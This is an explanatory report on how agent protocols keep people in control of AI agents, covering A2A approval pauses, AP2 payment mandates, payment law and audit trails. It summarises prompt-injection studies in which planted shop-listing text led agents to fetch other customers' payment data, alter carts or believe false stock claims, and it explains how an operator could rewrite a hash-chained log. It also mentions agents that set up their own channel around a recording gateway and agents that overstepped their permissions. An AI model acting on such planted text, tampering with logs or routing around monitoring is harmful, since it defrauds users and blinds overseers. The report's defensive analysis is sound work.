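In A2A, the agent doing the work can pause a task to ask for information or authorisation. In an example from A2A's specification, "Book me a flight" leads to a question about the route. The agent asks for authorisation when it needs a credential or a person's approval to continue. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the client may answer, negotiate or refuse, and that a client working for another agent can pause its own task and pass the request up to that agent. If the agency's agent finds only a $460 fare, its request could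 pass through the assistant to the traveller.

Under A2A, pausing a task for approval does not itself grant permission, and agents may not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task. A2A otherwise leaves it to implementers, credential issuers or extensions to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The agent's own rules determine when a step needs approval. An assistant that receives an approval request can answer it without consulting the user, unless its developer has ruled that out.

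Stopping a job is even less certain. A2A has a cancel request, but the agent that receives it only has to try to stop the task. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, documentation for an agent framework, warns that a "canceled" status does not prove that the program has stopped. Cancelling the task also doesn't return a seat the agent has already bought.

### Five protocols compared

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five specifications as of June 2026: MCP; A2A; IBM's ACP; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents and their reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. They scored each specification on six criteria drawn from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and business regulation, giving two points for "supported", one for "partial" and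 none for "absent". They counted only functions that the specification itself defines, not those developers could build on top of it.

| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Recorded dissent | Human escalation | Audit and replay | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
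| ACP | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 2 |

The criteria suit groups of agents that make decisions together. In the paper's example, five agents judge whether a system design meets compliance rules. A low score for voting or recorded dissent therefore matters little to the traveller, whose assistant acts only for her. Human escalation does matter to her, but the finding that no protocol supports it has some problems.

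The paper gets some of its history wrong. It dates A2A's move to the Linux Foundation to 2026, a year late, and describes A2A as public for "6+ months" when it had been out for fourteen. ACP had merged into A2A ten months before the comparison. These errors don't affect the matrix, but the paper's treatment of A2A's pauses does. Kang and Diponegoro found no way in A2A to escalate to human authority, and they mention neither pause. The authorisation pause was in the protocol by version 0.2.1, from around May 2025, according to A2A's older specification. The paper defines "partial" as a construct that meets some of a criterion's requirements, which the authorisation pause does.

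The paper considers MCP's elicitation and rejects it as a request for user input, because it does not route community decisions to a person on the basis of confidence or risk. But the paper's definition of escalation mentions only "routing decisions to human authority" and the conditions for doing so, not a community. Under that definition, a "partial" rating is also defensible here. MCP and A2A would then score two points each, still a very low result.

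Part of the finding still holds after the correction. In the paper's example, an escalation message includes a trigger (average confidence below 0.6), a named recipient (the vice-president of engineering) and the disputed claims. For the traveller, an equivalent rule would be "if the fare exceeds $400, ask me". Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for such a rule, so each developer decides whether to include it and how to represent it.

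### Whether people read what they approve

Even if developers followed every recommendation and asked before each action, users might approve requests without reading them. The best recent figures on how people respond come from programmers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether people clicked without reading or most requests were fine, because it doesn't show how many of the approved requests were harmful.

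In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to rely less on approving actions beforehand and more on stopping the agent when needed. This can work in programming, where a user can watch the agent and restore an earlier version of a file. It would suit payments much less well, because money is harder to get back.

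Older research on warnings suggests that habit is part of the explanation and that design matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a third of Firefox's. One difference was that Firefox remembered a user's exception by default, so it repeated warnings less often.

Attackers can also exploit approval requests. In 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password kept triggering login requests until the contractor accepted one. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that text planted in material an agent reads could lead the agent to present a long approval request in which a harmful command was easy to miss. Approval therefore protects the user only as far as the request describes the action accurately, and in many products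 the agent helps write that description.

The volume of requests is a problem even without attackers. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take about 83 hours, more than ten people could do in eight-hour days without a break. If the reviewers approve 93% of the requests, they spend about seven minutes for every refusal.

Under risk-based approval, people review only high-risk actions. NHIMG, an industry site on machine identity, recommends that companies allow tightly limited low-risk calls automatically and require a person's approval for irreversible, far-reaching or regulated ones. If 1% of the 10,000 actions need approval, reviewers see 100 a day. Reviewing them takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, or about one working day at five minutes each.

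The weak point is the filter that picks the 100 actions for review. Anthropic has built such a filter for Claude Code, using a model to judge actions in place of the user, and reported that it missed about 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, that a filter of this quality passes an average of 8.3 of them to reviewers, and that reviewers who spend five minutes on each recognise 90% of those. People then stop about 7.5 of the 10. To match that, reviewers who check all 10,000 actions for 30 seconds each would have to catch 75% of the harmful ones, hour after hour, when only one request in a thousand is harmful. That seems unlikely, but the 90% is a guess and the 17% comes from programming, so the comparison only illustrates the trade-off.

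A filter must also be able to identify the requested action. MCP helps because each call contains the tool's name and arguments. Servers can also attach notes about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. AGNTCY points out that A2A messages have no field naming the requested operation, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. It suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may already do, because otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it.

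A tool's name is also not enough to decide whether a call needs human approval. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval*, the documentation of an open-source project, separates the danger of a tool from the decision to let a particular call run. The same booking tool can buy one seat or forty. A rule requiring the traveller's approval for any purchase above $400 would apply to an order for forty seats, but an agent that bought them one at a time for $390 each would spend $15,600 without asking for approval. The rule also needs to cover the running total, which somebody has to track across both agents.

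There may be no standard for how often an agent should ask for approval, as NIST noted. The companies that build assistants mostly decide, and they have a commercial reason to keep interruptions rare.

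## Signed mandates in agent payments

If a user disputes a purchase made by her assistant, the shop or the bank may have to refund it, so both want evidence of her approval that does not depend on trusting the assistant. AP2, Google's payment protocol, provides this evidence through signed mandates.

### Why card payments expect a person

When a person pays by card online, the shop sends the card number and the amount through a payment processor and a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. The bank has only indirect evidence that she is the buyer, such as the right security code or a familiar device. If the purchase looks risky, the bank can ask her to confirm it in her banking app through a system called 3-D Secure. If she later denies making the purchase, under card network rules the shop generally bears the loss if it skipped this check, and the bank bears it if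 the shop used the check.

PayPal describes authentication, authorisation and accountability in this system as "bound to the user's real-time presence". Software that buys on the user's behalf breaks that link. An assistant that holds the card details may pass the same tests as the cardholder, so the issuer cannot distinguish a purchase she wanted from one the assistant made by mistake. Filters for automated behaviour may also block purchases she did want. If she told the assistant to go shopping, she may still be telling the truth when she says "I never bought this". AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop, the issuer and the payment processor as parties who might be accountable in such cases.

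### How AP2 changed between 2025 and 2026

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. Version 0.1 supported card payments with the user present and had three mandates. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), the user signed an intent mandate containing her goal in free text, the shop signed a cart mandate, and her wallet signed a payment mandate for a particular card.

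Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two types of mandate, a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers a specific purchase, while an open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find. Ordinary software can check these limits, such as a maximum price and a list of acceptable products. Under the old design, someone had to interpret a goal such as "running shoes, not too expensive".

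Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The alliance's Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, develops specifications for agent purchases. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how users delegate actions to agents. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the payments group will review and further develop what it received, so version 0.2 is a starting point and not yet a FIDO standard. The donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field, according to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, but the card networks now lead the group that will write the next version.

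### Who signs and who checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products and buys them from the merchant. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant payment processor handles the charge. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms. The other four roles may use a language model, but the trusted surface must run on ordinary, predictable code so that a model never controls the approval screen.

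The shop signs the finished checkout, and both closed mandates contain a hash of that signed document. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code, so no one can use an approval for one order to pay for another.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and shops; the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider for her | Shop |
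| Closed checkout | The checkout that the shop signed, and its hash | The user or provider if she is present, otherwise the agent | Shop |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, payment method, dates and repeat purchases; the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider for her | Wallet, card network and payment processor |
| Closed payment | Payee, exact amount, payment method and the checkout's hash | The user or provider if she is present, otherwise the agent | Wallet, card network and payment processor |

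AP2 has two ways to establish that the user agreed. In the first, she holds a digital credential from an issuer that the shop and wallet trust, such as her bank, and signs with a key tied to it. In the second, the agent's provider shows her the terms on its own trusted surface and signs with its own key, so shops and wallets must rely on the provider's assurance that she agreed. One company may also fill several roles or even all five, so the maker of an assistant could run the agent, the approval screen and the wallet. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, but an outsider cannot see whether it does.

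### Buying shoes under $120

Suppose the traveller needs running shoes for her trip and wants to spend less than $120. If she is present when the assistant buys them, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The assistant searches and puts one pair at $109 in a cart.
2. The shop creates a checkout with the product, the price and the total, and signs it.
3. The assistant asks her wallet which payment methods she has and picks a card.
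4. It drafts the closed checkout and payment mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
5. She sees the shoes, the shop, the card and the $109, and approves with her fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
6. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The assistant gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop compares the mandate with its current checkout and starts the payment.
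8. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

The $120 limit does not have to appear in any of these documents, because the traveller enforces it herself when she reads the price. Since she approves the final order, an ordinary web checkout could often replace the whole procedure, as AP2's designers note.

The mandates do more if she is absent. Say the shoes now cost $139, and she wants the assistant to buy them when the price drops. She first approves two open mandates, which in simplified form look like this:

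```
open checkout mandate
  shops:    Shop A, Shop B
  items:    1 pair of Model X, size 8, blue or grey
  key:      the assistant's public key
  expires:  Friday, 18:00

open payment mandate
  amount:   at most 11999 (US cents)
  payees:   Shop A, Shop B
  key:      the assistant's public key
  link:     hash of the open checkout mandate
  expires:  Friday, 18:00
```

She then puts her phone away. When Shop B lowers the price to $109, the assistant fills a cart and the shop signs the checkout. The assistant signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The wallet checks that 10,900 cents is within the limit and that Shop B is a permitted payee. The shop checks the item, the quantity and that it is on the list itself. If every check passes, the payment goes through as before.

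The assistant can withhold constraints that a purchase doesn't involve. For example, it can show Shop B only the part of the list that names Shop B. A shop or wallet must reject a mandate containing a type of constraint it cannot interpret. It can also return an error called `unresolved_constraint`, which lets the assistant bring the traveller back to approve the final order. This is the closest an agent protocol comes to the missing rule "if the price exceeds my limit, ask me", but the shop or wallet triggers it, and the traveller cannot require it in advance.

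The open payment mandate can also limit an agent that buys forty things one at a time. A recurrence constraint sets how often the agent may use the mandate, and a budget constraint caps the total. The budget works only if the wallet keeps a running sum. Without a recurrence constraint, the agent may use the mandate only once. AP2 requires the shopping agent to avoid signing overlapping purchases (MUST) but makes it optional for wallets, networks and processors to reject them (MAY). The mandatory part of the rule therefore applies to the party that AP2's own security analysis treats as a potential attacker.

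The format also has smaller problems with units. AP2 defines the maximum in the amount constraint as a whole number of cents, but the documentation's example is 100.50. The budget constraint takes any number, and its example, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. If a developer entered a budget of 12000, meaning cents, the wallet might allow $12,000 instead of $120.

AP2 does not yet cover one agent passing a mandate to another. If the assistant delegated the purchase of the shoes or the flight to an agency's agent, the agency could not use the traveller's mandate.

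### What a signature leaves open

If every check succeeds, a shop or bank can establish that someone with the right key approved these terms, that nobody has changed them since, that the payment belongs to this checkout, and that any purchase the agent signed alone falls within the limits in the open mandate. The last point matters for human control because it holds even if the model misbehaves. If a hijacked assistant requests a $500 payment that exceeds the limits, the wallet will reject it.

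None of this shows that the limits match what the traveller wanted. The assistant drafts the mandate from her request. If she asks for running shoes and it lists trail shoes as acceptable, the only safeguard is that she notices before approving. The earlier evidence on approval prompts gives reason to doubt that she always would. AP2's documentation presents the user-signed checkout mandate as the answer to purchases an agent makes because it "hallucinates", but this holds only if she reads and understands what she signs.

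The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they try to contain the damage. In their example, a product listing tricks the agent into a poor purchase, and the mandate's constraints keep the loss within set limits.

Debi and colleagues published the first attack tests on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). They built a shopping system that followed AP2's rules for purchases made with the user present, and showed that planted text could change product rankings and expose another customer's payment data. They ran only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, on one Gemini model.

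Louck and colleagues went much further in September 2026. They ran AP2's unmodified sample software, whose 51 customers were fictional, and played a dishonest shop that controls only the text of its listings. They tested the small Gemini models associated with AP2's sample agents:

| What the listing tried to change | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup of payment methods | Instruct the agent to fetch another customer's details | 45 of 50 (90%) |
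| The cart | Instruct it to add an item, change a price or redirect the payment | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| The choice of product | Claim, for example, that the cheaper product is out of stock | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The researchers reached these rates by improving the wording of their attacks over several rounds. The attack on the lookup, for instance, worked in 32% of trials at first, then 60%, then 90%. The rates show what a persistent attacker could achieve against this software, and ordinary shops would cause far fewer failures. The 73.3% rate is for the successor to the sample agents' default model, while the false claims worked against the default model in 23.3% of trials.

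Mandates cannot stop the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists. Against the others, a mandate's protection depends on its limits. AP2's sample agent for an absent user sets a list of payees and a maximum amount, and Louck and colleagues applied both checks to the results of a further experiment on 27 models. The payee list caught all 634 redirected payments. A maximum equal to the original price caught all 534 inflated prices, in which a $349 item cost $401.35 at settlement, but missed all 597 cases in which the shop added an extra item without raising the total. AP2's list of acceptable items, which was not part of this check, should catch an extra item listed on a separate line, since the cart may contain only listed items. It would miss an accessory the shop had bundled into the same product.

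False claims are the hardest to deal with. Suppose Shop B sells one suitable pair for $89 and another for $119, and its listing falsely describes the cheaper model as discontinued. The assistant buys the $119 pair, which costs less than $120 and appears in the shop's catalogue at that price. If the mandate's item list covers both pairs, every signature is valid. Louck and colleagues' structural checks, which compare the cart with the listing, also rejected none of 68 carts produced this way. The traveller loses $30. A limit can cap such a loss but not prevent it.

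The suggested remedy is to ask the user whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that stated no budget, but none of the 8 that did. The traveller has stated a budget, so if the rule treated it as permission to spend up to $120, it would let the $119 pair through. She would be asked only if she set her limit closer to what she expects to pay.

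The choice of model made a large difference. Across seventeen Google models, false claims worked in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials. They worked in 41.1% of trials with GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% with Claude Opus 5, which often resisted them by checking with the shop first. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant model, but AP2 has no field where a shop, bank or user could see which model is shopping or how well it resists false claims. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when a tester pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve when it found the same sentence on a web page.

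In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment and demonstrated all eight on a system they had built, since no complete public deployment existed. The ratings assume that nobody has added protections, so they help identify which threats to check but don't measure how often attacks would succeed. Several threats don't depend on the model being fooled. For example, AP2 can run as an extension of A2A, and if two agents fail to agree on the extension, badly written software may continue the purchase without it, and therefore without mandates.

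### Who has to prove that a person agreed

Other companies have written payment protocols with different aims. For human control, the useful points of comparison are whether a protocol requires evidence that a person approved the purchase and who checks that evidence.

| Protocol | Must a person have approved? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Yes, either the purchase itself or limits on it | Shop, wallet, card network and payment processor |
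| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Yes, the framework exists to record what the user approved | Mainly whoever settles a dispute |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes, in the assistant, but the shop receives no signature from her | The assistant's operator; the payment provider enforces the resulting limit |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's signature does not prove it | The shop checks the agent; approval needs a separate check at payment |
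| x402 | No | Nobody; the seller's side checks the wallet's signature and funds |

Verifiable Intent is the closest to AP2. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, notes that Mastercard developed it with Google. Mastercard contributed it to FIDO at the same time that FIDO received AP2. Louck and colleagues classify it as proof after the fact, which helps settle disputes but does not stop a bad purchase.

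In the protocol OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, the buyer confirms the order inside the assistant, and the payment provider creates a token that works at one shop, for a limited time and up to a maximum amount. The token limits what the traveller can be charged for her shoes. But the shop has to trust the assistant's operator that she confirmed the order, just as it would have to trust the agent's provider under AP2 when the provider signs for her.

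Visa's protocol mainly helps shops identify agents. It builds on the signed web requests of Web Bot Auth, and the shop checks an agent's signature against the keys of agents that Visa recognises. Shop B can then tell that the assistant is a known shopping agent and not a bot that copies prices. The shop still can't tell from this check whether the traveller approved these shoes, so the card network or the issuer has to establish that when the payment arrives.

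An x402 payment happens within an ordinary web request. The agent asks for something, such as a data file, and the seller's server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price, a currency and an address. The agent's software signs a transfer for that amount and repeats the request with the signature attached. The seller, or a service acting for it, verifies the signature, transfers the digital currency over a blockchain and delivers the file. Any person or program that controls the wallet's key can pay. This is practical for purchases worth a fraction of a cent, which no one would want to stop and approve by hand, and it lets anyone use x402 without a gatekeeper. Any limit has to come from the wallet's software or the amount of money in it, though AP2 can add one, and its sample software includes an x402 purchase under an open mandate.

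On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they had begun work on a Know-Your-Agent framework. According to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*, the framework should let card networks, wallets, agent platforms and online marketplaces recognise trusted agents across payment systems. Each company would keep its own approval and risk checks. The framework builds on Visa's protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol. The companies are collaborating through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convenes.

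The name echoes "know your customer", the duty of banks to verify their clients. Judging by the announcement, the framework lets the three systems recognise the same agent. A developer would not have to register an assistant three times, but a recognised agent can still buy the wrong item. The companies have yet to publish the details that will determine whether a user's approval passes between the systems along with the agent's identity. This will be particularly important for wallets, since a wallet operator often handles the login, the approval and the money, and needs someone else's proof less than a shop does.

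### Who pays for the wrong shoes

How payment law in Europe and the United States treats a payment depends largely on whether the customer authorised it. Legislators wrote the rules with people in mind, and mandates fit some rules better than others.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments that a customer starts, which means she must prove her identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The rules also require "dynamic linking": she must see the amount and the payee, and her approval must be valid only for them. A closed payment mandate that she signs herself fits this well because it contains both the amount and the payee. An open mandate gives a maximum amount and a list of shops, so she approves the payment without seeing the exact amount and may not know the payee.

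When the assistant finds the $109 shoes, a European bank can therefore ask the traveller to confirm, which defeats the purpose of shopping in her absence. It may instead apply an exemption, such as the one for shops on her list of trusted payees, but the exemption for small payments ends at €30. Or the shop can start the payment under an agreement she authenticated earlier, as a subscription service does. She can demand a refund of such a payment within eight weeks if the agreement did not state the exact amount and the charge exceeded what she could reasonably have expected. Since she approved up to $120, she would struggle to argue that $109 was more than she could have expected.

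If a customer denies authorising a payment, her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day unless it suspects her of fraud. The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used her card does not necessarily prove that she authorised it. A court might treat a signature from her AI assistant's provider with similar caution.

American law has separate rules for credit cards (Regulation Z) and for debit cards and bank transfers (Regulation E). A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. A debit card holder's liability can grow from $50 to $500 or more, depending on how quickly she reports the problem. Her bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error, or 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime. But one rule in the official guidance on Regulation E is awkward to apply to AI agents. If a customer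 gives her card to a person who then exceeds her authorisation, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it.

That guidance uses a relative or co-worker as its example, but "person" in these regulations also includes organisations, so a bank might argue that the traveller gave her card to the company behind the assistant. She could reply that a mandate differs from handing over a card, because the bank or wallet received her limit and could have enforced it.

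| What happened | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used her card | Her bank refunds her, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent | She owes at most $50 on a credit card; on a debit card it depends on how fast she reports it |
| Her agent spent $150 despite the $120 limit | Probably unauthorised, because she never agreed to $150 | Unclear, and riskier for her on a debit card |
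| Her agent bought the wrong pair for $119 | Authorised, but she can usually return goods bought online within 14 days | Authorised, so she depends on the shop's return policy or must show that the goods were not as agreed |

AP2 should make the middle case rare, since the wallet would refuse the payment. It helps little in the last case, which the attack tests suggest is the hardest to prevent. American contract law doesn't help the traveller much either. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

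Shops and banks have a reasonable case for leaving losses from an agent's mistakes with the user. The user chose the agent and set the limit, and an honest shop delivered exactly what the signed checkout listed. If shops had to pay for the mistakes of other companies' agents, many would turn agents away. The mandates favour the shop in these disputes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the guide to using AP2 with Google's shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business".

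One argument for charging the assistant's operator is that the operator is better able to prevent the mistake. It picks the model, and Louck and colleagues found that this choice changed the success rate of false claims from 1.2% to 73.3%. The traveller cannot test how easily a model is fooled, and the product has no label showing it. An operator with a million customers can also spread the cost of occasional errors. But an operator that had to pay for errors would have a reason to ask for approval more often, and a hobbyist who publishes a free agent could hardly pay for every user's mistaken purchases.

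It would make sense to separate the causes of a wrong purchase. A shop that lies about its stock should pay for the purchases it gained by lying, and existing consumer protection law largely supports this. If the assistant misread a clear request, the operator is better able than the user to prevent the next error. If the user was present and approved a clear description of the wrong shoes, she has the weakest claim, though she keeps her right to return them.

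AP2 is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability, but it leaves the allocation of liability to others and the details of dispute resolution outside its specification. Card networks will probably settle most disputes under their own rules, long before a court does. Mastercard and Visa could then write the rules on how much a mandate counts in a dispute, while their representatives chair the group that decides what a mandate contains.

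The mandates and receipts may also omit the evidence the traveller needs most. They can show that she allowed up to $120, that the assistant spent $119, and that Shop B accepted the order for the pair in the checkout. But they don't have to preserve the statement in the shop's listing that the $89 pair was discontinued, and the shop can delete it the next day.

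## What audit trails record and who can check them

Missing evidence is a bigger problem when a purchase passes through several agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. To claim a refund, she has to know which of the three agents made the mistake, and she can't find out unless their records link her request to each handover.

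An audit trail is a record of actions from which a third party can reconstruct what an agent did and under whose authority. Software companies keep other records that look similar. A debugging log helps a developer find faults, and the developer can change or delete it at will. A trace follows one request through several programs and shows how long each step took. Monitoring means watching a running system to raise an alarm if something goes wrong.

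The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also treats detecting incidents in near-real time and reconstructing them afterwards as separate goals, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. The same data can serve both, but a company that collects traces to find slow programs often keeps only a sample, so the disputed booking may be missing. CISA warns that even a fully connected log can be useless in an incident if it lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

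### What a useful entry contains

Suppose the agency's agent books the traveller a $460 seat although her limit was $400. A useful entry would contain:

| Field | Example | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agency's agent, with its operator and model version | Which company and which software acted |
| Principal | The traveller, perhaps under a pseudonym | Whom the agent acted for |
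| Authority used | Her approval at 14:02: one seat, at most $400 | Whether the agent exceeded its limits |
| Input | The fare list the agent read | Whether false information misled it |
| Action | Book one seat for $460 | What it tried to do |
| Result | Airline confirmed | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| Time | 14:06:11 | Whether approval came before or after the booking |

Investigators can't recover a missing input by running the agent again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. The audit trail's record of the agent's authority also has to include the price limit, which an OAuth scope usually lacks.

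The two most detailed proposals for such entries are both incomplete. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires twelve fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, its outcome and the time. It has no required or optional field for the principal, so the agency could follow the format without recording whom it booked for. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample entry for an action includes the user, the agent, the chain of delegation and the scope, but not the input or the result. They describe their field names as placeholders.

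They also propose a separate entry for every change in an agent's permissions. If a traveller revoked her approval and the agent then booked with a token that still worked, the entries would show the revocation followed by the booking.

Sharif adds a field for recording whether the entry was written before or after the action. A company could write an "approval" after a purchase to match what the agent did. He therefore requires two entries for payments by high-risk systems, one for the decision to allow the payment and one for its result. The first entry is good evidence only if someone outside the company can confirm when it was created.

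### A hash chain over three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, the same kind of short code that ties AP2's mandates to a particular checkout. In Sharif's format the rule is:

```
previous hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N-1)
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function whose output has 64 characters. This example uses made-up codes of four characters, in a log that the assistant's operator keeps:

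| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, traveller asks for one seat, at most $400 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:05, assistant accepts an offer of $460 without asking her | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 14:06, assistant receives the booking confirmation | b940 | 2f6d |

If the operator deletes entry 2, an auditor can find out as follows:

1. She computes the hash of entry 1 and gets 7c1e.
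2. She reads the previous hash in entry 3, which is b940.
3. The two codes differ, so someone has removed or altered an entry between them.

Changing the $460 in entry 2 to $390 would fail the same test, because the entry's hash would no longer be b940.

But the operator can defeat this check because it holds the whole log. After deleting entry 2, it writes 7c1e into entry 3 as the previous hash. This changes entry 3's own hash, say to e385, and every code in the log matches again. Only someone who already had 2f6d can tell that the log has changed. Removing the last entry is easier, since no later entry refers to it. Signatures don't prevent either change if the operator has the signing key.

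The remedy is to give the latest hash to a party the operator doesn't control, such as a timestamping service. Nobody can read the booking details from the code 2f6d, but it commits the operator to those three entries. Sharif recommends storing a hash of the whole session in a separate system, but the operator can rewrite the session freely until that hash is stored.

Events that were never recorded are harder to detect. If the assistant's software never records that it accepted $460, the confirmation comes directly after the traveller's request in the log, the chain is intact and the lodged hash matches. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes checks on whether a sequence of entries is complete. These checks can detect an entry missing from the sequence, but not an event that was never entered, because it leaves no gap.

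A better defence is to put the recorder in a gateway that the agent's requests must pass through. The gateway can write an entry before it forwards each request, so the assistant cannot make a booking through it without leaving a record. This works only if the agent has no other way to send requests, and operators can be wrong about that, as OpenAI agents showed in July by setting up their own channel. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit entries, which is true if another company runs it. If the assistant's operator runs it, the gateway protects the log from the agent but not from the operator.

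### What developers can use now

Most existing tools connect records rather than protect them. The W3C's Trace Context standard defines a web header with one identifier for a whole job and another for the step that led to the current request. If the assistant, the agency and the airline all pass on the job's identifier, anyone with all three logs can reconstruct the booking. But any of the three can start a new identifier and break the connection.

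OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for traces, and its conventions for AI agents set standard names for items such as the agent, the model and the tool it called. *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap*, from Arthur, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems, advises developers to emit a trace for every model call, tool call, data retrieval and use of a credential. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and responses by default. This protects privacy, but it also omits the input that a dispute about a misleading fare list would depend on. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that Trace Context would need an extension to carry identity, delegation and the state of an authorisation.

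A2A's optional Traceability extension adds correlation identifiers so that agents can connect their steps. Kang and Diponegoro still rate A2A's audit support as absent, because the extension defines no tamper-evident log and no way to replay events.

Agents' logs remain proprietary and differ from vendor to vendor, according to *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2025), which proposes to the IETF a shared format for recording conversations with agents. That proposal, Sharif's, Emirdag's and the architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts. Anyone may submit such a draft, which has no formal standing and lapses after six months unless renewed. Companies and research groups that answered NIST's call for comments on agent security, including Splunk and the Partnership on AI, also called logging standards underdeveloped, according to *Securing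 AI Agents* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026).

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duty. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that deploys it to keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants would need logs, but the traveller's booking assistant probably would not. The Act does not require hash chains or a copy of the logs outside the company.

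The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both new dates. Sharif's August 2026 draft still gives the old date.

American guidance describes the records in more detail, but it is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the practices include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's tool calls and reasoning. Agents should have no access to the logs, and operators should keep records of rejected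 tool calls as well as successful ones. A rejected call can be the only sign that an agent tried to exceed its limits.

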